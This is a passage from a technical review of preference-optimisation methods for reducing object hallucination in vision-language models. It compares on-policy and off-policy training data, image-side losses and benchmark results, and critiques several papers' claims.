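| All three | 22,000 | 16.6% | 5.1% | 84.1 |

Used alone, data with false prompts barely changed the per-caption rate but improved the model's answers to yes-or-no questions. Adding the long descriptions brought the largest drop, 23 points. An experiment of this kind cannot establish that long descriptions are the most valuable type or that false prompts are nearly useless.

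Each type is tested only in combination with those added before it, so the order might affect the results. The result for long descriptions, for example, might depend on the presence of false prompts. The difference can be large. The least-attended tokens lowered the per-caption rate by 12 points when they were added last, with 10,000 pairs, but by only 3 when they were used alone in the comparison with noise, with 6,000 pairs.

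Another problem is that the amount of data grows with every row. Fu and colleagues found that more data in the same proportions also improved the results, so part of each gain may come from quantity. A better experiment would train on each type alone and on every combination of two, with the same number of pairs in each run.

Training on all three types of data lowered the share of descriptions with a false object under misleading prompts from 85.1% to 52.0% and raised coverage from 36.3% to 49.5%. Fu and colleagues did not test a model trained without the false-prompt data, so it is unclear how much of this improvement came from those data. BPO, which has no such data, also lowered the share of mentioned objects that were false in this test, from 39.1% to 22.3%, compared with 14.3% for HDPO. Much of the effect could therefore come from general improvements in how the model uses the image.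 HDPO also has an advantage in this test because the same model wrote the false statements for both training and testing, following the same procedure.

Even after this training, over half of the descriptions still contained a false object when the prompt was misleading.

### Provoking errors in reasoning models

Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, and hallucinations can start in that reasoning. Fang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Through the Chain*, tested reasoning models with about 7 billion parameters. On AMBER, two of them hallucinated more than Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the non-reasoning model used for comparison. They also gave less attention to image tokens. This may be partly because attention weights add up to 1, and a long chain of reasoning adds many text tokens that share that total.

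Fang and colleagues then sorted the answers by whether the reasoning contained a false object. The answer usually contained one when the reasoning did, and almost never when it didn't. They describe this as a causal analysis, but they did not alter the reasoning to see whether the answer would change. A cluttered photograph could cause errors in both the reasoning and the answer. The finding still makes the reasoning a sensible target for training.

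Their method, C3PO, starts with supervised fine-tuning. Software removes the 10% of tokens in the model's reasoning that it scores as least informative, mostly words like "that" and "is", and the model learns from the trimmed version. Next comes preference training. The preferred response consists of reasoning that a larger model, Qwen3-VL-30B, has corrected, followed by a reference answer. There are three dispreferred responses for each question:

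- the model's ordinary output,
- its output when a random 30% of the visual tokens are masked, and
- its output when the prompt tells it to rely on its language prior and "intentionally introduce hallucinations".

A model instructed to hallucinate invents details on request rather than by mistake. Its output may resemble an injected hallucination more than a real error, because the model generates it as a plausible falsehood. When the image is masked instead, the model's task is still to answer correctly.

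The loss for the reasoning compares the corrected version $z_w$ with each of the three dispreferred versions $z_l$ separately. With $\rho$ as before,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{reasoning}} = -\mathbb{E}\sum_{l=1}^{3} \log \sigma\big(\beta\,\rho(z_w; m) - \beta\,\rho(z_l; m)\big)$$

Unlike in POVID, each dispreferred response has its own $\sigma$, so an easy one does not weaken the signal from the others. A second loss of the same form covers the reasoning and the answer together. Ordinary DPO allows the preferred text to become less probable than under the reference model, so a third term penalises this.

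The table shows CHAIR's per-caption rate on 300 COCO photographs at each stage.

| Model | Before training | After trimming only | After preference training |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Onevision | 36.7% | 40.0% | 35.0% |
| Orsta-R1 | 40.7% | 39.7% | 35.3% |
| MM-Eureka | 44.0% | 40.7% | 40.0% |
| MM-R1 | 37.0% | 35.3% | 35.0% |
| ThinkLite | 41.7% | 41.3% | 38.0% |

All five models improved overall, by 1.7 to 5.4 points. These gains are much smaller than HDPO's or POVID's on LLaVA-1.5. For MM-Eureka and MM-R1, nearly all the improvement came from the trimmed reasoning, and preference training added less than a point. For R1-Onevision, trimming hurt performance, but preference training more than made up for the loss.

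The triggers contribute even less. When Fang and colleagues left out both the masked images and the instruction to hallucinate, Orsta-R1's rate rose from 35.3% to 37.0%, a difference of five captions on 300 photographs. A GPT-based measure of hallucinated sentences also rose, from 26.3% to 28.4%, so the effect is probably real. But because they removed both triggers together, the experiment doesn't show which one helped.

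### Training a model to hallucinate

Triggered errors can also be used without changing the original model. *Alleviating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Hallucination-Induced Optimization* (Lyu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) trains a copy of the model to hallucinate as much as possible, then subtracts the copy's tendencies from the original model's scores as the original writes.

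Lyu and colleagues train the copy with DPO in reverse, using the corrected answers from RLHF-V but treating the hallucinated answer as preferred and the corrected one as dispreferred. They also add other words to which the model itself gives a high probability, so that the copy learns to favour several possible errors at once. Some of these words may be correct, but they accept this because the human corrections counterbalance them.

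When the original model is about to write a word, both models produce logits, the scores that a language model converts into probabilities. If $\ell$ is a word's logit in the original model and $\hat{\ell}$ its logit in the hallucinating copy, the combined score is

$$(1+\alpha)\,\ell - \alpha\,\hat{\ell}$$

For a correct word $c$ to beat a hallucinated word $h$, the copy must favour $h$ strongly enough:

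$$\hat{\ell}_h - \hat{\ell}_c > \frac{1+\alpha}{\alpha}\,(\ell_h - \ell_c)$$

Lyu and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 1, so the model writes the correct word only if the copy scores the wrong word higher by more than twice the original's margin. Suppose the original gives "fork" a score of 5.0 and "plate" 4.5. If the copy gives them 6.0 and 3.0, the combined scores are 4.0 for "fork" and 6.0 for "plate", and the model writes "plate", the correct word. If the copy gives them 5.3 and 4.5, the combined scores are 4.7 and 4.5, and the model still writes "fork".

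Visual contrastive decoding, an earlier method, uses the same subtraction but takes the second set of scores from the original model when it is given a noisy image. This often isn't enough, because noise does not reliably raise the score of the specific wrong word. In the paper's example, the correct word is "people", but the original model would write "table". Subtracting the scores for the noisy image changes this to "fork", which is also wrong, whereas subtracting the scores of the trained copy gives "people".

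On 500 COCO photographs, this method lowered LLaVA-1.5's per-caption CHAIR rate from 50.0% to 41.4%, compared with 48.6% for visual contrastive decoding. The descriptions grew from 101 to 110 words on average and still mentioned about 77% of the real objects, so the improvement doesn't come from shorter or vaguer text. It is smaller than the best results from preference training, and the method adds computation during generation because both models have to process every word.

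## Whether a model learns from errors that are not its own

An error that GPT-4V writes into an answer may be one that the trained model would never make. Some researchers argue that training against such errors achieves little, and that both answers in a preference pair should be on-policy, meaning that the model is likely to produce them itself. Yang and colleagues made this case for VLMs, and Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing LVLMs with On-Policy Data for Effective Hallucination Mitigation*, added a mathematical argument. The case has three premises:

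1. DPO only reweights what the reference model can already write, so it cannot teach an answer that this model almost never produces.
2. Answers that people or other models write or correct are improbable under the reference model.
3. Lowering the probability of an improbable error leaves the model's habitual error in place.

All three are true in some circumstances, but none is true in general.

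### Whether DPO can teach an improbable answer

The best model under the DPO objective multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by a factor that grows with the reward, so an answer with zero reference probability stays at zero whatever its reward. Yang and colleagues make the same point using the KL divergence, which grows without limit if the trained model assigns non-negligible probability to an answer whose reference probability approaches zero. They conclude that DPO can never learn such an answer.

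However, no answer has a probability of exactly zero, because the softmax function that language models use gives every token a positive probability. An unlikely answer can become likely without an extreme reward. With $\beta = 0.1$, an answer with a reference probability of one in a million becomes as probable as all other answers combined if its reward is about 1.4 ($0.1 \times \ln 10^6$) higher than theirs. Under the Bradley-Terry model, an answer with that advantage wins about 80% of comparisons.

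Yang and colleagues also argue from the gradient that when an improbable answer becomes somewhat more probable, its log-ratio may rise enough to push the training weight nearly to zero, even though the model is still very unlikely to write the answer. Whether this happens depends on how much of the text is unfamiliar.

Suppose the model gives "red" a probability of 0.6 and "white", the word in the corrected answer, a probability of 0.01. For the two to become equally probable, the DPO margin must reach $0.1 \times \ln(0.6/0.01)$, or about 0.41. The weight starts at 0.5 and is still 0.40 at that point.

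Now suppose GPT-4V rewrites the whole answer in its own style. Over 100 tokens, the model gives each token of its own answer a probability of 0.8 and each token of the rewrite 0.3. The margin needed is $0.1 \times 100 \times \ln(0.8/0.3)$, or about 9.8, and the weight at that margin is about 0.00006. Training on this pair would effectively stop long before the margin got that large. The pair might still help, because the model can stop writing "red" without adopting GPT-4V's style.

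Yang and colleagues' definition also works poorly for long answers. They call an answer on-policy if its probability under the reference model exceeds a small threshold $\epsilon$, whose value they do not give. An answer of 100 tokens with a probability of 0.8 each has a total probability of about 2 in 10 billion, even though it may be typical of the model's output. The average log-probability per token is more informative, and they use it in their experiments.

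One of these experiments used 200 answers that GPT-4V had substantially corrected. Ordinary DPO hardly changed the average log-probability of the tokens in these answers, but fine-tuning the model on corrected answers before DPO clearly raised it. For the smaller LLaVA-1.5, the average KL divergence from the original model was 0.039 after DPO alone and 0.371 after fine-tuning and then DPO.

These results fit the premise, but the learning rate may explain much of the difference. Fine-tuning used a learning rate 20 times that of the DPO stage that followed, and a low learning rate changes a model little whatever the data. Although the corrected answers were now on-policy, that DPO stage moved the fine-tuned model only 0.025 from its starting point, compared with 0.039 for DPO on off-policy answers.

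DPO without the extra fine-tuning also worked. On Object HalBench, it cut the share of descriptions with a false object from 55.7% to 23.0%.

### Whether written answers are improbable

Yang and colleagues count a correct answer as on-policy if it was in the model's supervised fine-tuning data. POVID's preferred answers qualify because they come from LLaVA's instruction data, which is also part of LLaVA-1.5's training data. By this standard, only the dispreferred answer in a POVID pair is off-policy, and most of its text may match the preferred answer, as in the example with two men in a boat.

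Some injected errors are also errors that VLMs habitually make. In Hu and colleagues' comparison, some of the objects that GPT-4 invented were among those that VLMs hallucinated most.

Corrections can also be close to what the model would write. In OPA-DPO, Yang and colleagues' method, GPT-4V corrects the model's own answer, with instructions to change as little as possible, so often only a few words are improbable. Even those may be among the model's most probable candidates, since the correct word often has a fair probability when the model writes a false one. The premise fits best when a person or a larger model writes the preferred answer from scratch.

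In their appendix, Yu, Xu and colleagues instead define data as on-policy if the current model generated them. The two definitions usually agree, but they can differ when a person writes the sentence to which the model assigns the highest probability, such as "There is a white toaster". The DPO loss depends only on the probabilities, so it is the same whoever wrote the sentence.

### What happens to the habitual error

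Suppose a photograph shows a knife and a plate, and the model has to complete "there are a knife and a". It assigns a probability of 0.6 to "fork", its habitual error; 0.3 to "plate", the correct word; and 0.1 to "spoon", the error GPT-4V wrote into the dispreferred answer. The table shows the result of one gradient step of size 1 on the logits of the three words.

| Training step | "fork" (habitual error) | "plate" (truth) | "spoon" (injected error) |
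|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Lower "spoon" | 0.71 | 0.26 | 0.03 |
| Raise "plate" and lower "spoon" | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.03 |
| Raise "plate" | 0.32 | 0.59 | 0.09 |
| Raise "plate" and lower "fork" | 0.19 | 0.72 | 0.09 |

Lowering only the probability of "spoon" makes the model worse, because "fork" gains most of the freed probability. This is the danger the premise describes. But DPO also raises the probability of the preferred answer, and "plate" then overtakes "fork" even though neither answer in the pair contains "fork".

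The choice of error still matters. The step multiplies the ratio of "plate" to "fork" by $e$, or about 2.7, when the rejected word is "spoon", and by $e^2$, or about 7.4, when it is "fork". Rejecting the injected error, "spoon", works slightly less well here than having no rejected answer. This is because raising "plate" alone lowers the logits of the other words in proportion to their probabilities, so it mainly lowers "fork".

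Training on an injected error can fail completely if it does not make the true answer more probable. DPO can make both the true answer and the injected error less probable, and a third answer, such as "fork", could then become more probable. Yang and colleagues saw preferred answers lose probability in their experiments and found that this hurt the results, so they added a term to the loss that penalises such a drop.

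The pair may also concern a different part of the answer from the one the model gets wrong. If the model tends to invent a man at the till in the shop photograph, training on a pair about the colour of the toaster does little to correct this error.

The example may underrate injected errors because it treats the three logits as separate. In a real model, words share parameters, so training the model not to mention an unseen spoon may also discourage it from mentioning unseen forks. This could help explain why POVID's injected errors were effective even without the noisy images.

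### A proof with narrow conditions

Yu, Xu and colleagues try to prove that off-policy training leaves the dominant hallucination dominant. Let $h$ be a hallucinated word that is currently the most probable, $c$ a correct word and $g_t$ the probability of $h$ minus that of $c$ after $t$ training steps. Their Remark 4.1 is that

$$g_{t+1} \ge g_t \ge 0$$

for every correct word $c$ except the target word $z$, the one that training raises.

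This exception greatly weakens the result. If training raises "plate", the remark implies only that some other correct word, such as "dish", still ranks below "fork". That is harmless once "plate" ranks above both, which the table shows can happen after a single step.

The proof in their appendix also models ordinary supervised training on one target word, with no rejected answer and only the last layer of the model trainable. The derivation does not depend on where the target word came from, so the result would apply equally to on-policy data.

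The first inequality is also the wrong way round. Their own update formula subtracts a nonnegative quantity from the gap between $h$ and $c$, so the gap shrinks or stays the same. The same formula applies to any two words other than the target. In the table, for example, training that raises "plate" reduces the gap between "fork" and "spoon" from 0.50 to 0.23. The weaker claim that $h$ stays ahead of $c$ still holds when the steps are small.

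### Ranking the model's own answers

The example suggests that a model's habitual errors work better in rejected answers than injected errors do. To use habitual errors, researchers have to find them in the model's ordinary output. *RLAIF-V* (2024) has the model answer the same question about the same image several times under the same conditions. The answers tend to be similar in style, so a comparison between them mostly reflects their accuracy. Another open model checks the answers one claim at a time, which is easier than judging a whole answer.

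In *Self-Consistency as a Free Lunch*, Han, Hao and colleagues (2025) turn the claims in a description into yes-or-no questions and put them to the model that wrote it, rather than to a second model. They prefer the description with fewer claims contradicted by the answers. In a manual check, LLaVA-1.5's "no" answers were correct 94% of the time for questions about whether an object exists, 80% for attributes and 77% for relations. Training on the resulting preference pairs reduced the share of AMBER descriptions with a false object from 36.4% to 10.3%.

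The weakness of ranking is that every answer may contain the same error. If 95% of the model's answers about a photograph mention a fork that is not there, two random answers differ about the fork only 9.5% of the time. Even among eight answers, the chance that at least one omits the fork is 34%. Ranking therefore works worst on the most persistent errors. Yang and colleagues say this is why RLAIF-V needs a lot of data and several rounds of training.

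### Correcting answers and making the corrections familiar

OPA-DPO corrects the model's answers, so it can also deal with errors that appear in every sample. It has four steps:

1. LLaVA-1.5 answers questions about images.
2. GPT-4V scores each sentence from 1 to 4 and corrects the wrong ones with as few changes as possible.
3. Supervised fine-tuning on the corrected answers and on reference answers makes both more probable.
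4. DPO starts from the fine-tuned model, which is also the new reference model. The corrected and reference answers are preferred to the original ones.

The third step is meant to bring the corrections on-policy. It also makes the dispreferred answers slightly less on-policy, because the model generated them before fine-tuning. Yang and colleagues caution that GPT-4V's feedback can contain hallucinations.

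With 4,800 examples, combining fine-tuning and DPO lowered the smaller LLaVA-1.5's rate on Object HalBench from 55.7% to 13.0%, compared with 28.0% for fine-tuning alone and 23.0% for DPO alone. The additional gain may not come from on-policy data, since the combined version also trains for longer on correct answers. Coverage on AMBER fell from 51.6% to 47.9%, so part of the improvement may come from responses that describe less of the image.

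The loss also weights sentences by their scores. Yang and colleagues write that this focuses training on the errors, but in their table correct sentences have the highest weight, 2.5, and completely wrong ones the lowest, 1.0.

### Catching the first false sentence

Peng, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Object Hallucinations via Sentence-Level Early Intervention*, compare single sentences. Their method, SENTINEL, has LLaVA-1.5 write several versions of the next sentence in a description. Software extracts the objects each version mentions, and two object detectors look for them in the image. An object counts as real if both detectors find it and as hallucinated if neither does. The method ignores objects that only one detector finds.

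Each preference pair consists of a preferred sentence that mentions only real objects and a dispreferred one that mentions a hallucinated object. The preferred sentence becomes part of the description, and the process repeats for the next sentence. Every pair therefore follows text that should contain no hallucinated objects, and training targets the point where an error would first appear.

About 8,600 such pairs reduced the smaller LLaVA-1.5's rate on Object HalBench from 52.7% to 4.3%. The details of the method matter a great deal:

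| Change to SENTINEL | Descriptions with a false object |
|---|---|
| None | 4.3% |
| Preceding text is the model's ordinary output | 8.6% |
| Preceding text contains hallucinations | 14.3% |
| Disputed objects count as hallucinated | 8.3% |
| Disputed objects count as real | 10.3% |
| Whole descriptions as pairs, with ordinary DPO | 10.1% |

In all of these variants, the model itself generates the sentences, so the differences between them are not due to whether the data are on-policy.

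### Judging whole answers

Yu, Xu and colleagues return to whole answers but require the preferred one to be free of hallucination, not just better than the other. They train a classifier, built on the small open model Qwen2-VL-7B, to estimate the probability that an answer contains a hallucination. LLaVA-1.5 writes five answers to each question, and they use the answer with the lowest probability as the preferred response and the one with the highest as the dispreferred response. If all five probabilities fall on the same side of 0.5, they drop the question.

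This filter keeps bad answers out of the preferred half of each pair, and training without it raised the hallucination rate on Object HalBench from 13.7% to 19.0%. But the filter also removes the questions the model always gets wrong, so the training doesn't directly address those errors.

The classifier's labels are doubtful. They come from DeepSeek-V3, a text-only model that compared LLaVA-1.5's answers with the preferred answers in POVID's dataset. The preferred answers are not reliably correct, and DeepSeek-V3 could not check them against the images.

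In the first of two training rounds, the preferred answers come from existing datasets and the dispreferred ones are the model's own hallucinated answers. This round lowered the rate only from 55.0% to 48.7%. The second round uses the classifier's pairs and a loss that gives more weight to pairs the model cannot yet tell apart. It lowered the rate to 12.3%.

### Giving the model a visual hint

ViPSy, which Nam and Jeong published in June 2026, tries to make the sampled answers depend more on the image:

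1. LLaVA-1.5 writes eight captions of a photograph, and an image generator turns each caption into a new picture.
2. A larger VLM, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, compares each picture with the photograph and lists what they share. It then merges the lists into a short "visual cue".
3. LLaVA-1.5 describes the photograph eight times with the cue in its prompt.
4. Qwen2.5-VL-72B picks the best-supported and worst-supported descriptions. Its instructions ask for a worst description that is plausible but probably unsupported, not merely short or vague.

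The cue is used because objects in the photograph should recur in many of the generated pictures, while invented ones should not. A hallucination that appears in most of the captions could recur too, but the comparison with the photograph should then remove it.

The prompt does not include the cue during DPO. Before training, 51.3% of the model's descriptions on Object HalBench contained a false object. After training, 4.0% did when Nam and Jeong's method used the cue, and 7.6% did when they left it out. Most of the improvement therefore came from sampling and judging the model's own answers.

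### How the methods compare

Nam and Jeong tested these methods and several others on the smaller LLaVA-1.5. Two methods in the table have not been described yet. HA-DPO has GPT-4 correct model-written descriptions and uses the originals as dispreferred responses. LLaVA-RLHF trains a reward model on human judgments and then uses reinforcement learning on the model's fresh answers. For Object HalBench, the first figure is the share of descriptions with a false object, and the second is the share of mentioned objects that are false.

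| Method | Source of the errors | Object HalBench | AMBER: CHAIR | AMBER: Hal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | – | 51.3% / 25.9% | 7.9% | 36.8% |
| LLaVA-RLHF | Model's own answers | 52.6% / 26.9% | 9.8% | 46.4% |
| HALVA | Injected | 41.3% / 20.5% | 6.8% | 33.3% |
| HA-DPO | Sampled, corrected by GPT-4 | 39.0% / 19.6% | 6.6% | 30.9% |
| POVID | Injected, and triggered by noise | 31.6% / 16.3% | 5.4% | 28.7% |
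| TPR | Model's own facts, edited into an answer | 11.0% / 5.8% | 3.6% | 20.4% |
| RLAIF-V | Sampled | 8.6% / 4.1% | 2.9% | 15.8% |
| OPA-DPO | Sampled, corrected by GPT-4V | 8.6% / 5.1% | 2.7% | 13.7% |
| SENTINEL | Sampled | 5.3% / 3.0% | 2.8% | 13.6% |
| ViPSy | Sampled | 4.0% / 2.6% | 1.8% | 9.6% |

The four best methods all use sampled errors, and the two that rely mainly on injected errors do much worse. But using the model's own errors is clearly not enough to ensure good results. HA-DPO uses them as dispreferred responses and does worse than POVID, while LLaVA-RLHF learns from newly generated answers throughout and does slightly worse than the untrained model. TPR shows that heavy editing can work well when the facts come from the model.

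The methods differ in many other ways. RLAIF-V uses an open VLM to judge the answers, SENTINEL uses object detectors, and ViPSy uses a 72-billion-parameter VLM released after POVID. HALVA and SENTINEL apply the loss to phrases or sentences instead of whole answers. RLAIF-V trains in several rounds and ViPSy in one. ViPSy also adjusts the image encoder, which SENTINEL leaves unchanged. The amount of data is a less likely explanation for the ranking, since HALVA used 21,500 examples and ViPSy only 7,000.

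The comparison does not include coverage, so it cannot show how much of the best methods' success comes from mentioning fewer things. ViPSy's lead over SENTINEL is also small, at four descriptions on a test with 300 images.

POVID's place in the ranking is also uncertain, because its injected errors look moderately useful in some tests and nearly useless in others. It improved on the untrained model by 20 percentage points in Nam and Jeong's test, 19 in Peng and colleagues' and 18 in Yu, Xu and colleagues'. But it gained only 5 points in Yang and colleagues' test and about as much in He and colleagues'.

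### What the controlled experiments change

Experiments within one paper are more informative because they keep most of the method the same. The table covers four such experiments and gives the share of descriptions on Object HalBench that contain a false object.

| Experiment | What changes | On-policy version | Off-policy version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Fine-tuning on the corrected answers before DPO | 13.0% | 23.0% |
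| Yu, Xu and colleagues | Who writes the preferred answer | 13.7% | 24.3% |
| Nam and Jeong | Who writes both answers | 4.0% | 21.6–30.6% |
| Peng and colleagues | Who words both answers | 4.3% | 4.8% |

An experiment by Yu, Xu and colleagues is the cleanest evidence for on-policy preferred answers. In the second round of training, they replaced each preferred answer with the dataset's reference answer and kept the model's own dispreferred answer. The result was much worse, although still far better than the 48.7% after the first round. Part of the difference may come from the reference answers' length or mistakes, rather than their low probability under the model.

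Nam and Jeong had GPT-5 mini, Qwen3-VL-30B or Qwen2.5-VL-72B write the eight descriptions in place of LLaVA-1.5. This caused the largest loss in the table, but the result is hard to interpret because a strong model's worst description may contain no false object, and training on the pair would then teach little about hallucination.

The experiment by Peng and colleagues suggests the opposite. GPT-4 reworded both sentences of every SENTINEL pair, which should make LLaVA-1.5 less likely to produce them, but the hallucination rate rose by only half a point. The rewording presumably kept the objects that LLaVA-1.5 had hallucinated, so the model was still learning from its own errors, in different words. If so, whether a pair targets an error the model tends to make matters more than whether the model would have phrased it that way.

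None of these four experiments changes only the source of the rejected answer. Two earlier comparisons come closer to doing so, and neither shows an advantage for the model's ordinary errors. In POVID, with the same preferred answers, using injected errors as the rejected answers reduced hallucination more than using errors the model made on noisy images. In BPO, answers generated from noisy image vectors worked slightly better as rejected answers than the model's ordinary answers, but the test was general, and some of the ordinary answers may have been correct.

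A direct test would start from answers in which the model actually hallucinated. If it wrote "a knife and a fork", for example, the preferred answer would replace "fork" with "plate". The rejected answer would keep "fork" in one training run and replace it with "spoon" in the other.

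## Using an altered image as the dispreferred side

Sometimes the wording alone is enough to identify the better answer in a preference pair, for instance because the better answers in the dataset name fewer objects. A model can then lower the DPO loss without learning anything about images. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *mDPO*, call this "unconditional preference". To address it, they add a second kind of pair, in which both sides have the same answer but the dispreferred side has an altered image.

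### Learning which answer reads better

*PEA-DPO* (2026) measures how much an image $m$ adds to the log-probability of an answer:

$$\ell(y; m) = \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x, m)}{\pi(y \mid x)}$$

With this quantity, the gap between two answers splits into two parts:

$$\log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x, m)}{\pi(y_l \mid x, m)} = \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi(y_l \mid x)} + \big[\ell(y_w; m) - \ell(y_l; m)\big]$$

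The first term is the model's preference without an image, and the bracketed term is the image's contribution. DPO rewards an increase in their sum, whether the increase comes from the text or the image.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues tested how much the images matter in DPO. They trained Bunny-v1.0-3B, a small open VLM, on 10,000 preference pairs from Silkie, a dataset of answers from 12 VLMs, once with the images and once without them. On MMHal-Bench, where GPT-4 scores answers from 0 to 6, training with images raised the score only from 2.11 to 2.28, and training without them did about as well or slightly better.

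The images therefore added nothing measurable to this training. That doesn't prove the trained model ignores images when it answers questions. The comparison also covers only one small model and one dataset. When the two answers in a pair differ in a single visual detail, such as "white toaster" and "red toaster", their wording may reveal less about which one is preferred.

In *Symmetrical Visual Contrastive Optimization*, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2025) report that a VLM, before preference training, gave captions the highest probability with no image and the lowest with the matching image, on average over 1,000 examples. They take this as a sign that the model neglects images, but ignoring an image would leave the caption's probability unchanged. The presence of an image may simply make a different style of text more likely. It is harder to explain why captions were more probable with a contradictory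 image, such as a cat for a caption about a dog, than with the matching one.

### The image-side loss

Let $m'$ be the altered image and $\rho(y; m)$ the log-ratio of the trained model to the reference model, as before. The ordinary loss and the image-side loss are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\log \sigma\big(\beta\rho(y_w; m) - \beta\rho(y_l; m)\big)$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{image}} = -\mathbb{E}\log \sigma\big(\beta\rho(y_w; m) - \beta\rho(y_w; m')\big)$$

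Both sides of the second loss contain the same answer, so they don't differ in how well the answer reads. mDPO sums the two losses and an anchor term, $-\log\sigma(\beta\rho(y_w; m))$, which discourages the preferred answer from becoming less probable than it is under the reference model. OPA-DPO, described earlier, also includes an image-side term.

The loss is meant to make a correct answer more probable with the true image than with the altered one, but it depends on how the two log-probabilities have changed since the start of training. It can therefore fall while the answer is still more probable with the altered image. Suppose an answer's log-probability is −50 with the true image and −48 with the altered one, and training moves these to −49 and −48.5. The log-ratios are then +1 and −0.5, and with $\beta = 0.1$ the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.621.

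POVID uses an altered image to provoke a bad answer. Its noisy photograph of a knife and a plate leads the model to write "fork", and training makes "fork" less probable. The image-side loss instead needs no new text. It makes the correct answer, "a knife and a plate", less probable when the image has changed.

The new loss also lacks DPO's mathematical justification. In DPO, the factor $Z(x,m)$ cancels because both answers share an image. With an altered image $m'$, the factors $Z(x,m)$ and $Z(x,m')$ generally differ, so they do not cancel. *Mitigating Hallucination Through Theory-Consistent Symmetric Multimodal Preference Optimization* (2025) makes this objection, and Deng, Zou and colleagues (2026) develop it further in *Learning from Fine-Grained Visual Discrepancies*. An exact derivation would add $\beta \log \big(Z(x,m)/Z(x,m')\big)$ inside $\sigma$. Training does not change this term,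 so omitting it gives some pairs too much weight and others too little, but does not reverse the direction of any update.

When Deng and colleagues replaced ordinary DPO with the image-side loss, the average score over five benchmarks was 1.97 points lower with fully synthetic altered images and 0.56 points lower with local edits of the originals. However, the replacement also removes the direct comparison between a right and a wrong answer about the same image, which alone could explain the lower scores.

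### Crops, masks, edits and erasures

mDPO alters the image by "randomly cropping less than 20% of the original image". It aims to reduce answers that follow the question instead of the image, so the crop doesn't have to target a particular object. The clearest gain was on questions with a false premise about the image, where the Bunny model's average score was 1.50 after ordinary DPO and 4.17 after mDPO.

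**LPOI**, by Pesaran zadeh, Oh and Kim (2025), in *LPOI*, targets mentions of objects that are not visible. An object detector finds an important object, usually one named in the preferred answer, and software covers it step by step. With a list of five images, the mask hides 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the box around the object. A red circle draws attention to the masked area, and another VLM checks that the preferred answer no longer fits the fully masked image. With $S_k = \beta\rho(y_w; m_k)$ for the $k$-th image in a list of $L$, the loss is

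$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{list}} = -\log \prod_{k=1}^{L} \frac{e^{S_k}}{\sum_{j=k}^{L} e^{S_j}}$$

This loss is lowest when the answer's log-ratio falls each time the mask grows. For a list of two images, it reduces to the image-side loss above.

*Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Entity-Centric Multimodal Preference Optimization* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) introduces **EMPO**, which targets learned associations, such as assuming that a road has a car on it. GPT-4o mini lists the things that the question and answer mention. Stable Diffusion 2, an image generator, then deletes about 30% of them or replaces them with plausible alternatives. EMPO also adds a third loss in which only the question changes, and it gives extra weight to the words for the chosen objects.

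**P2-DPO**, by Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *P2-DPO*, targets two failures: misreading a region that the model attends to, and making errors when the image is slightly noisy. Repeating the on-policy argument, they have the model write both answers itself. For the first failure, it writes the preferred answer from $m^+$, the image together with a crop of the region it attends to most, and the dispreferred answer from $m^-$, the image with that region partly erased. So far this is a way of triggering hallucinations. The image-side part is a separate "calibration loss":

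$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cal}} = -\mathbb{E}\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x, m^+)}{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x, m^-)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x, m^+)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x, m^-)}\right)$$

The second ratio involves only the frozen model, so it is a constant threshold for each pair. The first ratio compares the trained model's actual probabilities, not their changes since the start of training.

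### What the image term contributes

The table shows the share of descriptions that contain a false object, measured on AMBER for P2-DPO and on Object HalBench for the others. The last column shows the results with only the image-side loss removed.

| Method and model | Untrained | Ordinary DPO | Full method | Without the image-side loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mDPO, Bunny-3B | 43.0% | 44.3% | 27.0% | 40.3% |
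| mDPO, LLaVA-1.5-7B | 54.7% | 49.0% | 35.7% | – |
| LPOI, LLaVA-1.5-7B | 49.7% | 42.3% | 24.3% | – |
| EMPO, LLaVA-1.5-7B | 52.3% | 19.1% | 7.2% | 10.8% |
| P2-DPO, LLaVA-1.5-7B | 36.4% | 34.5% | 26.7% | 33.1% |

mDPO gives the clearest result, since the image term accounts for 13 of the 17 points between ordinary DPO and the full method. Some of the improvement may come from describing less, because Bunny's coverage on AMBER fell from 74.1% after DPO to 67.4% after mDPO. On LLaVA-1.5 it fell only from 55.1% to 52.4%, which is still slightly above the untrained model.

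For EMPO, the image term accounts for less than 4 of the 12 points. The paper's introduction says EMPO reduces hallucination by 85.9% compared with DPO, but the results section shows that this figure is relative to the untrained model. Compared with DPO on the same data, the reduction is 63%. The training data also matter a great deal. When Wu, Shi and colleagues used POVID's pairs instead of RLAIF-V's, DPO reached 48.9% and EMPO 38.1%.

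P2-DPO's figures need more caution. The ordinary DPO run used human-corrected pairs from RLHF-V, not the pairs that the model wrote for P2-DPO. The ablation table also gives the full method a rate of 29.3%, not 26.7%. In that table, the calibration loss accounts for about 4 points, but the two figures for the full method differ by 2.6 points. On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a newer model, P2-DPO lowered the rate from 29.0% to 24.9%, while DPO on the RLHF-V pairs resulted in a rate of 29.3%.

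LPOI does not include a run that removes only the image term. The closest comparison is with mDPO, which Pesaran zadeh and colleagues retrained on the same data. It reached 30.7%, 6 points worse than LPOI, but the two methods differ in what they hide as well as in the number of images. An experiment on Idefics2-8B, another open VLM, removed the ordinary DPO loss and kept the image term. The model's rate was 6.3% before training, 6.0% with the image term alone, and 5.7% with the full method. The test used 300 descriptions, so each of these 0.3-point drops amounts to one description.

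Longer lists seemed to help Idefics2-8B, whose rate fell from 7.3% with three images to 6.7% with four and 5.3% with five. But the rate was 5.7% in the previous experiment, which used three-image lists and half as much training data, so differences of this size may be noise.

### When the altered image still fits the answer

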